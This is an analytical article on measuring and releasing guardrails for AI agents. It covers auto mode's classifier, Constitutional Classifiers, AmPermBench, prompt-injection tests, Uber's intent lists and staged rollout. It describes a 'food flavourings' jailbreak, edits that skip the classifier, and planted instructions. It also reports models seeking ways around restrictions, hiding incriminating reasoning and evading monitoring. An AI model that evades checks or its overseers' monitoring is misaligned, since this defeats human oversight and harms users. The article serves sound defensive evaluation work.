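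It's less certain that the redesign caught as many attacks as the prototype. On a sample of prompts from the earlier security test, the new classifiers let fewer attacks succeed than the prototype did. But Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one team found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public test focused on chemical weapons. The participants got faster feedback from an automatic grader than real attackers would, so their success doesn't prove that the new version was weaker.

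*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's reply together with the user's message. The earlier system evaluated them separately, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", so the reply looked harmless on its own. The exchange classifier can recognise the code, but it cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers.

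The researchers offset that extra computation by adding a classifier in front that needs less of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the more accurate classifier. As in auto mode, a false alarm at the first check adds computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the first check can be strict.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. This costs almost nothing. A single misleading word could make a probe raise a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, the system combines the two scores:

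final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This stage still uses the probe's evidence, whereas in auto mode the reasoning stage's answer replaces the fast stage's. Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes, but the combination can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate.

| Version | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
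|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, which fell by more than 96% from the separate classifiers to the final version. Refusals fell less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop by comparing the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from the 2025 paper. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% in the table, and the final version refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless questions, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused,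 so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The security results favour the newer versions, but they rest on few successful attacks. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and one in 198,000 attempts against the final version. At 95% confidence, the final version's true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the 0.019 measured for the separate classifiers. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

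## How is a guardrail tested, and why do published error rates disagree?

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 0% to 81%. All of them could be correct, because an error rate depends on the test cases as well as the guardrail. A team that wants to know how its own guardrail will perform needs to test it on several kinds of cases.

### The cases a team needs

A random sample of ordinary actions shows how often the guardrail will obstruct legitimate work. If a team tests only on attacks, a guardrail that blocks everything gets a perfect score. The sample has to be large because false blocks are rare. In 1,000 legitimate actions, a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would wrongly block about four, and one with a rate of 0.8% would block about eight. That difference could easily be chance. In 10,000 actions, the expected counts would be about 40 and 80, and the team could tell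 the two guardrails apart. Almost all ordinary actions are legitimate, so people need to judge only the blocked ones to estimate the false-positive rate.

A test with few benign cases can miss a high false-positive rate. *CodeIPI*, a prompt-injection test for coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no false positives in any run, but only 10 of its 45 cases are benign. A guardrail that wrongly flags 26% of benign cases would still produce no false positives on a set of 10 about 5% of the time.

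Harmless actions that look dangerous need a separate score, because they are too rare in a random sample to affect the overall rate much. Suppose 20 of 10,000 ordinary actions are force-pushes that developers requested by name. A new rule that blocked all 20 would add only 0.2 percentage points to the false-positive rate, even though it would make force-pushing impossible. A simple way to write test cases for such actions is to pair each past failure with a similar but legitimate action. If the failure was a refund based on a promise that staff never made, the paired case could be a refund based on a promise they did make.

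Confirmed past failures, both misses and false blocks, belong in a regression set that the team reruns after every change to check that old mistakes haven't returned. Without this check, a new exception for loyal customers could let through the false claim of phone approval that the shop had already dealt with. Sangfor's system runs a similar check on earlier threats before deploying a new version.

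However, testing only on past failures invites overfitting, in which a guardrail does well on the cases its builders used and worse on new ones. A blocklist of the exact commands in the regression set would score perfectly and stop almost nothing else. Overfitting can also happen without copying the cases. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a classifier's prompt on the same 52 failures, and each version has a true miss rate of 17%. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will typically miss only about four cases, or 8%. The team will choose that version, but it will still miss 17% of failures in use.

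To test whether a change works on attacks the builders haven't seen, the team needs fresh ones from people who don't build the guardrail. Once the builders have studied an attack, they can add it to the regression set, but it no longer tests how the guardrail handles unfamiliar attacks. The team therefore has to keep replacing its held-out attacks.

Finally, the team needs to run complete tasks with the guardrail on and off, because recorded actions can't show what an agent does after the guardrail blocks an action. The agent may find a safe alternative, give up, or cause the same harm with another tool.

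### Six miss rates for one guardrail

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich who built a test called AmPermBench. The lowest comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned.

| Dangerous cases | Number | Missed | Published by |
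|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Unauthorised changes to simulated company systems (AmPermBench) | 142 | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic updated the classifier | Not given | 7% | Anthropic |
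| Prompt injections during complete tasks (Trajectory Labs) | 720 | 0% | Anthropic |

Anthropic also changed auto mode between March and August 2026, so the rows describe different versions of it.

### What AmPermBench measured

AmPermBench gives a coding agent 128 requests to maintain simulated company systems by deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services or removing stored files. The requests vary in how direct the wording is, how many items they cover, and whether the environment is low-impact or high-impact. The items the user wants changed appear alongside similar ones that the agent should leave alone. For example, when a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the list also contains active and shared jobs.

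An action is authorised under the benchmark's rule only if everything it affects matches the ticket, owner and environment in the request. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and extracted 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Unauthorised: allowed | Unauthorised: blocked | FNR | Legitimate: blocked | Legitimate: allowed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
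| All 253 | 115 | 27 | 81.0% | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 | 27 | 70.3% | 22 | 47 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 42 | 0% |

Chance doesn't explain the gap between the 81% miss rate on AmPermBench and Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9–30%. The interval for AmPermBench is 73.8–87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated the AmPermBench interval by repeatedly sampling whole requests with all their actions, because a guardrail's results on actions from the same request tend to be similar.

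Overfitting may account for a little of the gap. Anthropic used its set of overeager actions to tune the fast stage and to decide what information the classifier should receive. The 17% may therefore be somewhat lower than the rate on new actions of the same kind.

### The actions that skipped the classifier

In AmPermBench, 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for cancelling jobs or deleting stored files, it often edited the file that held the simulated system's records. Auto mode doesn't review such edits because developers can reverse them through version control, but that reasoning is weaker if editing the file immediately changes a running system.

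This problem was worst in the tasks about stored files, which produced 78 of the 115 misses. The agent made 49 of those 78 changes by editing or writing files directly. Without the stored-file tasks, the overall miss rate would have been about 64%.

The 36.8% probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary work, because a real computing cluster doesn't usually keep its job list in an editable project file. But many companies store server settings in project files that other software applies automatically, and an agent could do serious damage by editing them. In October 2026, *Shall We Approve?* ran a later release of Claude Code, and edits inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

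The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, so fixing the coverage gap alone would not bring the miss rate close to 17%.

### Different tasks and different labels

Anthropic's set contains only actions that someone noticed. People are more likely to notice a deleted remote branch than a cancelled test job, so the set probably over-represents obvious dangers. AmPermBench contains many actions that look routine and are wrong only because they affect the wrong item. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it may have no way to check who owns a job.

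AmPermBench also counts all unauthorised changes equally, although a guardrail that missed only minor ones could be useful despite a high miss rate. Of the 115 misses, 59 occurred in the low-impact environment, where a mistake might waste only a few minutes of a developer's time. Auto mode also missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions in the high-impact environment, so it did not reliably block serious mistakes.

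Vague wording doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses. Ji and colleagues describe their instructions as deliberately ambiguous, but a quarter of the requests used a direct command. The miss rate was 80.8% for those, 87.8% for the vaguest wording, and 72.7%, the lowest, for a level in between. The number of items in the request may matter more. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, perhaps because deleting many things at once looks more suspicious. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the mix of tasks differed between the groups and the two confidence intervals overlap (83.3–100% and 65.6–88.9%), contrary to what Ji and colleagues say.

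The labels add some uncertainty to the miss rate. Claude Opus assigned them by applying the benchmark's rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed, which could change the miss rate more.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, handles disputed labels differently in a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in code. If reviewers disagree about a case, AWS removes it from scoring instead of relabeling it. This keeps wrong labels out of the results, but it would be risky for an agent guardrail, because the hardest cases are often the ones people disagree about. If a team removed every request like "clean up the PR", its published error rates would probably improve without any change to the guardrail.

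### Two very different false-positive rates

The two false-positive rates, Anthropic's 0.4% and the 19.8% on AmPermBench, can both be right for similar reasons. Suppose one in 100 ordinary legitimate actions resembles those in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocks 20% of these. Those blocks would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, half of Anthropic's 0.4%.

Error rates also depend on how researchers count blocks. Restarting services accounted for 13 of AmPermBench's 22 false blocks, and the agent often retried blocked restarts one at a time, so a single misunderstanding could count several times. Ji and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 29.5% for these tasks, which is 13 divided by all 44 actions. However, a false-positive rate should include only legitimate actions in the denominator. There were 40 of these, so the correct rate is 32.5%.

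Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls in its denominator included actions that skip the classifier, such as reading a file. If half of them skipped it, the classifier would have blocked 0.8% of the legitimate actions it reviewed.

Auto mode made little difference on complete tasks. Ji and colleagues ran the same 128 requests under both settings, and the agent safely finished 38 with permission checks bypassed and 42 with auto mode. The 42 included five more restart tasks and one fewer stored-file task. With only one run per request, the improvement could be due to chance.

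Anthropic's 17% miss rate is reasonable evidence that the March classifier caught most of the overeager actions Anthropic employees noticed, in the kind of work they do. AmPermBench gives teams a reason not to rely on auto mode to catch mistakes when an agent chooses among similar jobs, services or stored files and the agent picks the wrong one. Neither rate measures the share of all dangerous actions that auto mode misses in normal use.

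### Finding failures, fixing them and testing again

A team can learn more from a test than a single error rate. In Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The 2% loss applies to all the attacks the old version caught, which is usually a large group. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, leaving 78 misses. That is an improvement, though the new misses offset almost a third of the gain. If the old version had missed only 20 attacks, the new one would, at the same rates, catch 10 of those but miss about 20 of the others, making it worse overall. The two effects cancel out when the old miss rate is about 4%.

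Some of the changes may also be noise, because a classifier can classify the same action differently from one run to the next. Suppose it catches a certain attack half the time. If it misses the attack in the first test, it has an even chance of catching it in the second without any update. The catch rate will therefore tend to rise if testers rerun only the earlier misses, and fall if they rerun only the earlier catches.

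A team can measure this noise by running the old version again as a control. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) used control runs to compare two releases of Claude Code, a year apart, on the same 45 tasks. The researchers ran the newer release three times, and the older one solved 34 tasks, about as many as the control runs. They then used McNemar's exact test, which considers only the tasks that one run solved and the other didn't. The p-value was 0.62, which means that if the two releases were equally likely to solve each of those tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur 62% of the time. A guardrail team could use the same test on attacks that one version caught and the other missed.

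Anthropic does not report how much false blocks changed, so the classifier may miss fewer attacks partly because it has become stricter about all actions. To find out, Anthropic would have to run both versions on legitimate actions, including ones that resemble the attacks, such as pushes to private repositories.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no error rates, but it discusses when a guardrail should intervene, which affects how testers count misses. A guardrail can act when an agent introduces a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. If an agent writes a harmful script and the guardrail blocks only the attempt to run it, a tester who counts actions may record a miss, while one who counts completed attacks will record a success. Apollo, which offers similar exercises to other developers, also notes that intervening earlier may block work before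 any real danger exists.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts means

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, running each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would irreversibly harm a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

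Zero successes don't imply a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper bound is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent, and about 4% if the sample is treated as 72 scenarios. Running the same scenario ten times doesn't test ten different attacks. If 3% of all possible scenarios always succeeded and the rest always failed, a random set of 72 would contain no successful scenario about 11% of the time, and repeating each one ten times wouldn't change that. Trajectory Labs' repetitions do provide some information, since an attack that fails once may succeed on another run, so the appropriate bound depends on how much the results vary within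 a scenario.

Both bounds apply to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were not developed specifically against any of the models in the published results. An attacker who can practise on the current version of Claude Code may do better.

The test also reveals little about auto mode's own contribution. An attack succeeds only if the agent attempts the harmful action and the guardrail then allows it:

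P(success) = P(agent attempts it) × P(guardrail allows it)

With permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That is probably 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, with 720 attempts against each of the three models. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks, so the result would have been close to zero even with a poor guardrail. To test a classifier properly, a team needs attacks that fool the agent, or it can insert harmful actions into recorded sessions, as Apollo did.

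OpenAI's product had more attacks for its protections to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of 720 attempts (about 137) in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% of 720 (about 42) with Auto-review. The protections prevented around two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But Full Access also removes the sandbox's limits, so the difference isn't due to the reviewer alone. These averages could come from a few scenarios where attacks succeed almost every time or from many where they succeed occasionally, and the two cases would need different responses.

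Anthropic lists some limits on the comparison. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

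The day after publication, the software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Four days later, veganmosfet (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

The number of attempts also matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. VentureBeat compared how four companies report prompt injection and found that only Anthropic showed how success increased with repeated attempts, publishing coding results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1 and 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Readers can't rank the four companies from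 these results.

Even two results for the same model can be hard to compare. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The tests cover different attacks, but the two rates wouldn't conflict even if they covered the same ones, since zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

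### What a useful report must state

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, recommend recording the sample size, denominator, configuration, model, run and date with every score. They also recommend a baseline and enough repeated runs to distinguish an improvement from ordinary variation. The team, from the software company EPAM Systems, tested an email system's guardrail on 29 labelled cases and reported the false-block rate separately. The sample size matters because even if all 29 cases had been legitimate and the guardrail had blocked none, its true false-block rate could still have been about 10%.

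Readers also need to know where the cases came from, who labelled them, and whether the guardrail's builders had used them before. The report should give the counts behind both error rates, with confidence intervals that account for repeated attempts and related actions. It should separate the actions the guardrail reviewed from those that skipped it, because a better classifier can't catch actions that never reach it. Results from complete tasks, run with the guardrail on and off, would show whether the errors affected the user.

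A report should describe the tested configuration in more detail than the product's name. *Shall We Approve?*, for example, tested auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's. Davidovich and colleagues used one version of Claude Code for every Claude model in their study except Claude Opus 5, which that version couldn't run. They used a later release for Opus 5 and disclosed the exception. They also excluded the failed requests from the earlier attempt, because the software had failed before the model could respond. A guardrail report should likewise explain how it counts cases in which the classifier returned no verdict. If an outage blocks a legitimate action, the classifier hasn't misjudged it, but the user still can't proceed.

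Using the invented figures for the shop, a short report might read as follows:

"In September, version 12 of the refund check reviewed all 1,000 refunds the agent attempted. It wrongly blocked 38 of 950 legitimate refunds (4.0%, 95% interval 2.9–5.4%) and missed 10 of 50 unauthorised ones (20%, interval 11–33%). Two employees who hadn't worked on the check labelled every case under the policy of 1 September. They disagreed on 21 cases, which a manager decided. The check had no outages. It doesn't cover gift cards, and we haven't yet tested it against new attacks."

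## How is a changed guardrail released, and what forces the next revision?

A guardrail can pass its tests and still fail in use. A team can limit the damage by releasing each new version in stages. Suppose the shop writes version 13 of its refund check after the false claim of phone approval. The new version blocks any refund based on a promise unless the staff notes record the promise.

### One change, from test to rollback

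The team first tests version 13 offline on past failures and similar legitimate refunds, which takes minutes and puts no customer at risk. These tests can show that the new rule still misses the false approval or blocks a refund the manager did record. They won't catch a habit that nobody thought to test, such as one branch recording its promises in emails instead of the staff notes.

Shadow mode can reveal it. Version 13 judges September's 1,000 refunds, but version 12 still makes the decisions. Suppose the two versions disagree on 24 refunds, and staff judge each one:

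| Disagreement | Legitimate | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Version 13 would block, version 12 allowed | 16 | 6 |
| Version 13 would allow, version 12 blocked | 2 | 0 |

Both versions make the same mistakes on the other 976 refunds, so these 24 are enough to compare them. Version 13 would cut misses from 10 to 4 but raise false blocks from 38 to 52. If 14 of the 16 wrongly blocked refunds came from the branch that uses email, the team could give the check access to those emails and bring false blocks back to 38. To estimate the total errors of either version, staff would also have to judge a sample of the 976.

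In shadow mode, every customer still gets version 12's answer, so the team doesn't learn how customers or the agent would react to version 13's. An honest customer might find the manager's email, call the support desk or give up. The agent might explain the problem, or it might issue a gift card instead, which the refund check doesn't cover. If the agent can write to the staff notes, it might record the missing approval itself. Shadow mode also doesn't show how customers would react to a slow check, since nobody is waiting for its result.

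Teams can test some of the agent's reactions in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation in which each test begins just after the reviewer in Codex has denied an action. The agent can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry something similar, or exploit a bad configuration to avoid review. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, never tried to get around the reviewer.

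A person who didn't write the change should also review it, because error counts don't show whether a rule about promised refunds should cover promised discounts too, or whether someone lowered the pass mark after seeing the results.

Next, version 13 makes the decisions for a random 10% of customers. The team should assign versions by customer rather than by request, because otherwise a blocked customer could ask again and get version 12. This release can reveal complaints, workarounds and delays, but at this shop it covers only about 100 refunds a month. A problem that affects one refund in 500 has an 18% chance of appearing in a given month. The team may find such problems only after it enforces version 13 for everyone, when attackers also have more reason to study the new rule.

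If something goes wrong with version 13, the team restores version 12. That doesn't help customers whom version 13 has already turned away. To reopen their cases, the team needs a record of which version made each decision. Restoring version 12 also lets false approvals through again. And if the agent has changed since then, nobody may have tested it with version 12.

### How Uber releases a policy

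*Persona Guardrail* (October 2026) describes a similar sequence that Uber follows for its customer-facing agents. One classifier checks both the user's message and the agent's reply against lists of intents, which are plain-language descriptions of what users may ask and how agents may answer. Each agent has four lists, with allowed and blocked intents for each side of the conversation.

A language model drafts the allowed list for a new agent from the product requirements and the agent's code, including its tools, instructions and data sources. The first blocked list combines known attack methods with kinds of request outside the agent's job. The code shows what the developers built, but customers may ask for it in ways the developers didn't expect. Uber therefore runs the guardrail in shadow mode and adds any legitimate requests missing from the allowed list. Someone has to judge which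 requests are legitimate, because allowing every common request would eventually permit common kinds of abuse.

When Uber applies the lists to a live agent, it copies them into a frozen snapshot. Engineers change a policy by cloning the lists and editing the clone, so their edits can't affect customers until Uber releases them. The same snapshot goes through every later stage, and Uber can restore the previous snapshot without redeploying the classifier.

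All of Uber's agents also use a central blocklist of common attacks, so the company can respond to a new attack everywhere at once. But one bad entry could cause false blocks across all the agents, and restoring a single agent's lists might not remove that entry.

Uber releases a new policy only if it meets fixed thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on three sets of cases. One set contains clear-cut behaviour that should not change, another contains attacks and borderline cases, and the third comes from live traffic. Because the thresholds are separate, stopping more attacks can't make up for failing on ordinary requests, as it could with a single F1 threshold. Uber doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many false blocks it would accept.

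The company tests each change on different examples from the ones that suggested it. It keeps near-duplicates and variants of the same attack in the same group, so that the test doesn't contain a reworded copy of a case the engineers have studied. An independent reviewer must approve each policy before it takes effect.

After release, Uber tracks how often each guardrail blocks something, but a change in that rate is only a reason to investigate. Blocks could double because of an attack or because the allowed list omits a newly launched feature. New features, new attacks, changes in traffic and confirmed mistakes can all start another revision, but none of them changes a live policy automatically.

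### What Uber measured

Uber also built PAGE, a public benchmark of 2,180 messages to and from four assistants, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main results cover 2,000 of these messages, and the guardrail should block about half of them. The messages it should block include attacks and requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel.

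| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents, revised once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocked intents only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed intents and blocked intents | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

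With only the general description, the guardrail recognised most attacks but often missed harmless requests meant for another assistant. Listing the allowed intents mostly fixed this without increasing false blocks. Listing only the blocked intents worked poorly because nobody can list everything outside an assistant's purpose.

Part of the improvement comes from how Uber labelled the messages. It based the labels on the same allowed lists it gave the classifier, so the version with only a general description was scored against a policy that only the other versions were given. PAGE can therefore measure how well a classifier applies a list, but it can't show whether the list omits something customers need.

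Using an allowed list and a blocklist together produced the fewest misses but more than doubled false blocks. Compared with the revised allowed list alone, the combination blocked 27 more of the 996 messages it should have blocked and 46 more of the 1,004 it should have allowed. If only 1% of real messages should be blocked, the same rates would produce about 450 extra false blocks and three extra correct ones per 10,000 messages. Uber still uses blocklists in production and doesn't report how many false blocks they add.

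The engineers had revised the allowed list by studying errors on PAGE, so they repeated the exercise with separate parts of the benchmark. The original list scored 92.4% accuracy on one half, and a revised list scored 96.0% on the other half, which had not informed the revision. In a three-part test, a second revision cut misses from 5.1% to 2.7%, while false blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. That rise is about four messages, and each version was tested on a different third of the benchmark, so it could easily be chance.

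Another 180 messages combine a legitimate request with an attack or an out-of-scope request, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking makes sense if someone has hidden an attack in a hotel booking request, but a traveller who adds a harmless off-topic question would have their booking request blocked too.

Uber reports false-block rates below 1% and false-allow rates below 2% across various agents in production. To label live messages, a stronger model judges each one without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then decide the cases where the two models disagree and check a sample of those where they agree.

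Reviewing messages on which the two models agree matters because both can make the same mistake. Suppose they agree on 9,900 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers find no errors in a sample of 200 of those. Up to about 1.5% of the agreed verdicts could still be wrong, or nearly 150 messages, which is more than the 100 on which the models disagreed.

Uber gives no counts or dates for the production rates, and doesn't say whether false allows are a share of harmful messages or of all messages. The two rates can differ greatly. When Uber tested several classifiers on queries for one production agent, the one it selected let through 15% of general attack messages. If attacks made up 5% of traffic, that would be a false-allow rate of 15% of harmful messages, but only 0.75% of all messages.

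The false-block rate also seems to leave out very long requests. About 2.1% of the guardrail's prompts exceed a length limit, and Uber rejects them before they reach the classifier. If most of those contain legitimate requests, the limit blocks more legitimate users than the classifier does.

Uber designed its tests around an outside user who can only send messages to the agent and read its replies, so the tests exclude instructions planted in documents, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. The guardrail judges each message separately and doesn't inspect tool calls, so it could miss an attack spread over several messages, or a harmful action followed by an innocent reply. A polite but false claim that a manager promised a $180 refund would fall within the refund agent's job and could pass both checks.

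### A false alarm caught before enforcement

People who build a guardrail usually want to release it, which may influence how they interpret shadow results. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to prevent this by setting the release criteria before reading the data. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of language-model agents that writes daily reports. He built an observer to detect when the system had turned an internal error into believable but false content. The observer can lower a report's quality score and alert a person, but it can't block the report.

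The observer applies fixed rules, and a language model reviews anything they flag. Offline, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four good reports. But on the observer's first live run in shadow mode, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources used legitimately. The four good reports evidently contained no similar field. The false alarm would have recurred daily, but Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the observer then raised no alarms in 26 days of shadow mode.

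To move to enforcement, the observer had to have no unfixed recurring false alarms, have at least one confirmed detection or a period without alarms, and cost almost nothing on quiet days. The second criterion is weak because an observer that could never raise an alarm would also meet it. Wu had partly guarded against this by disabling each rule offline and confirming that the failure that rule was meant to catch then got through.

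A check before enforcement began also showed that the observer never loaded the setting that turned enforcement on, so it would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first day of enforcement, an audit showed that the observer's verdicts arrived too late to affect the quality score, even though the reports listed them as included. A team could find such faults by sending a harmless test case through the live system and checking that the guardrail works as intended.

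The observer raised no alarms in the 12 days of enforcement that Wu analysed, so its precision could not be calculated. By 5 October, it had logged another 56 runs without an alarm. There may have been no failures to catch, or the observer may have missed them. Its fixed rules had caught none of the four unfamiliar failures in the offline test.

The study covers one small system. Wu and his AI assistant, Claude, built the observer, labelled the test cases and analysed the results. Wu says he fixed the analysis rules before enforcement began, but he dates them 31 July, five days after the first enforcing run. This probably made no difference, because there were no alarms to interpret. The study is still a useful example of shadow mode catching an obvious recurring error, but it can't show how accurate the observer's alarms would be in use.

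### Changes that call for a new evaluation

A guardrail can become wrong without anyone editing it. In September 2026, another check in Wu's system discarded a correct report, and the user received only an alert. The report's format had changed four months earlier, so what the check counted no longer indicated whether the report was complete.

Longer tasks can expose failures that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work independently for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. A series of acceptable-looking steps could also lead to something OpenAI would not have approved.

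A persistent agent gains from repeated attempts just as an attacker does. If a guardrail has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, an agent that makes up to 20 different attempts gets through 88% of the time. A test with an agent that gives up after the first denial would not reveal this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause the session. The user can resume the session after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

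The company then restored limited access. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since tuned them to reduce needless interruptions. It gives no counts for the replay or the interruptions, so we can't tell how much the safeguards improved or how often they interrupted users. The model may also have behaved differently in the replay than it did the first time.

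A new model requires a new evaluation even if it behaves better. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

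Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, weaker detection or both. Astra also did better than Sol in tests that measured its actions directly, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But a team that uses a monitor to read an agent's reasoning would still need to check whether the monitor works as well on the new model.

New tools and data sources can invalidate the assumptions behind old test results. Uber's tests assume that outsiders can't alter what the agent reads. If an agent started reading restaurant reviews, anyone who could post a review could plant instructions, and the existing results wouldn't cover that attack. A new group of users can make the guardrail block too much. If the shop starts selling to businesses, a fraud check tuned on households may block a customer who asks for 40 refunds after a damaged delivery.

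Some changes don't need the full sequence. If the shop gives its agent a tool that can only look up opening hours, rerunning the regression tests is probably enough. A tool that issues gift cards needs new test cases, a period in shadow mode and a limited release, because it creates another way to lose money.

### Auto mode moves to new users

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, then made it the default for its own staff using Claude Code, and then for outside customers in stages. From 14 August 2026, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. Enterprise and cloud customers still had to choose it, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

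According to Anthropic's later documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default since Claude Code version 2.1.283. Earlier versions defaulted to it only on the individual and Team plans. Users can still choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

The new default is most likely to protect users who approved prompts by reflex. Anthropic didn't automatically change the setting for users who had already pinned a default, so those who had permanently bypassed permission checks may have gained nothing.

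Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes than other users. As in the comparison of flagged sessions, users chose auto mode themselves, so the most productive developers may have been more likely to adopt it.

By the time of the August change, Anthropic had also added rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and specify where the agent may share each. Organisations can now add their own bans, which apply even if a user asks for the action. These bans can prevent serious leaks, but a badly written one will block every employee who has a legitimate reason to share something.

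The October extension needs its own evidence because the results Anthropic published in August concern only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but someone who uses a Claude app to send emails or share documents faces different risks from a developer who runs shell commands. For example, information about uncommitted code doesn't help a classifier decide whether a client should receive an attachment.

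### Loosening and retiring guardrails

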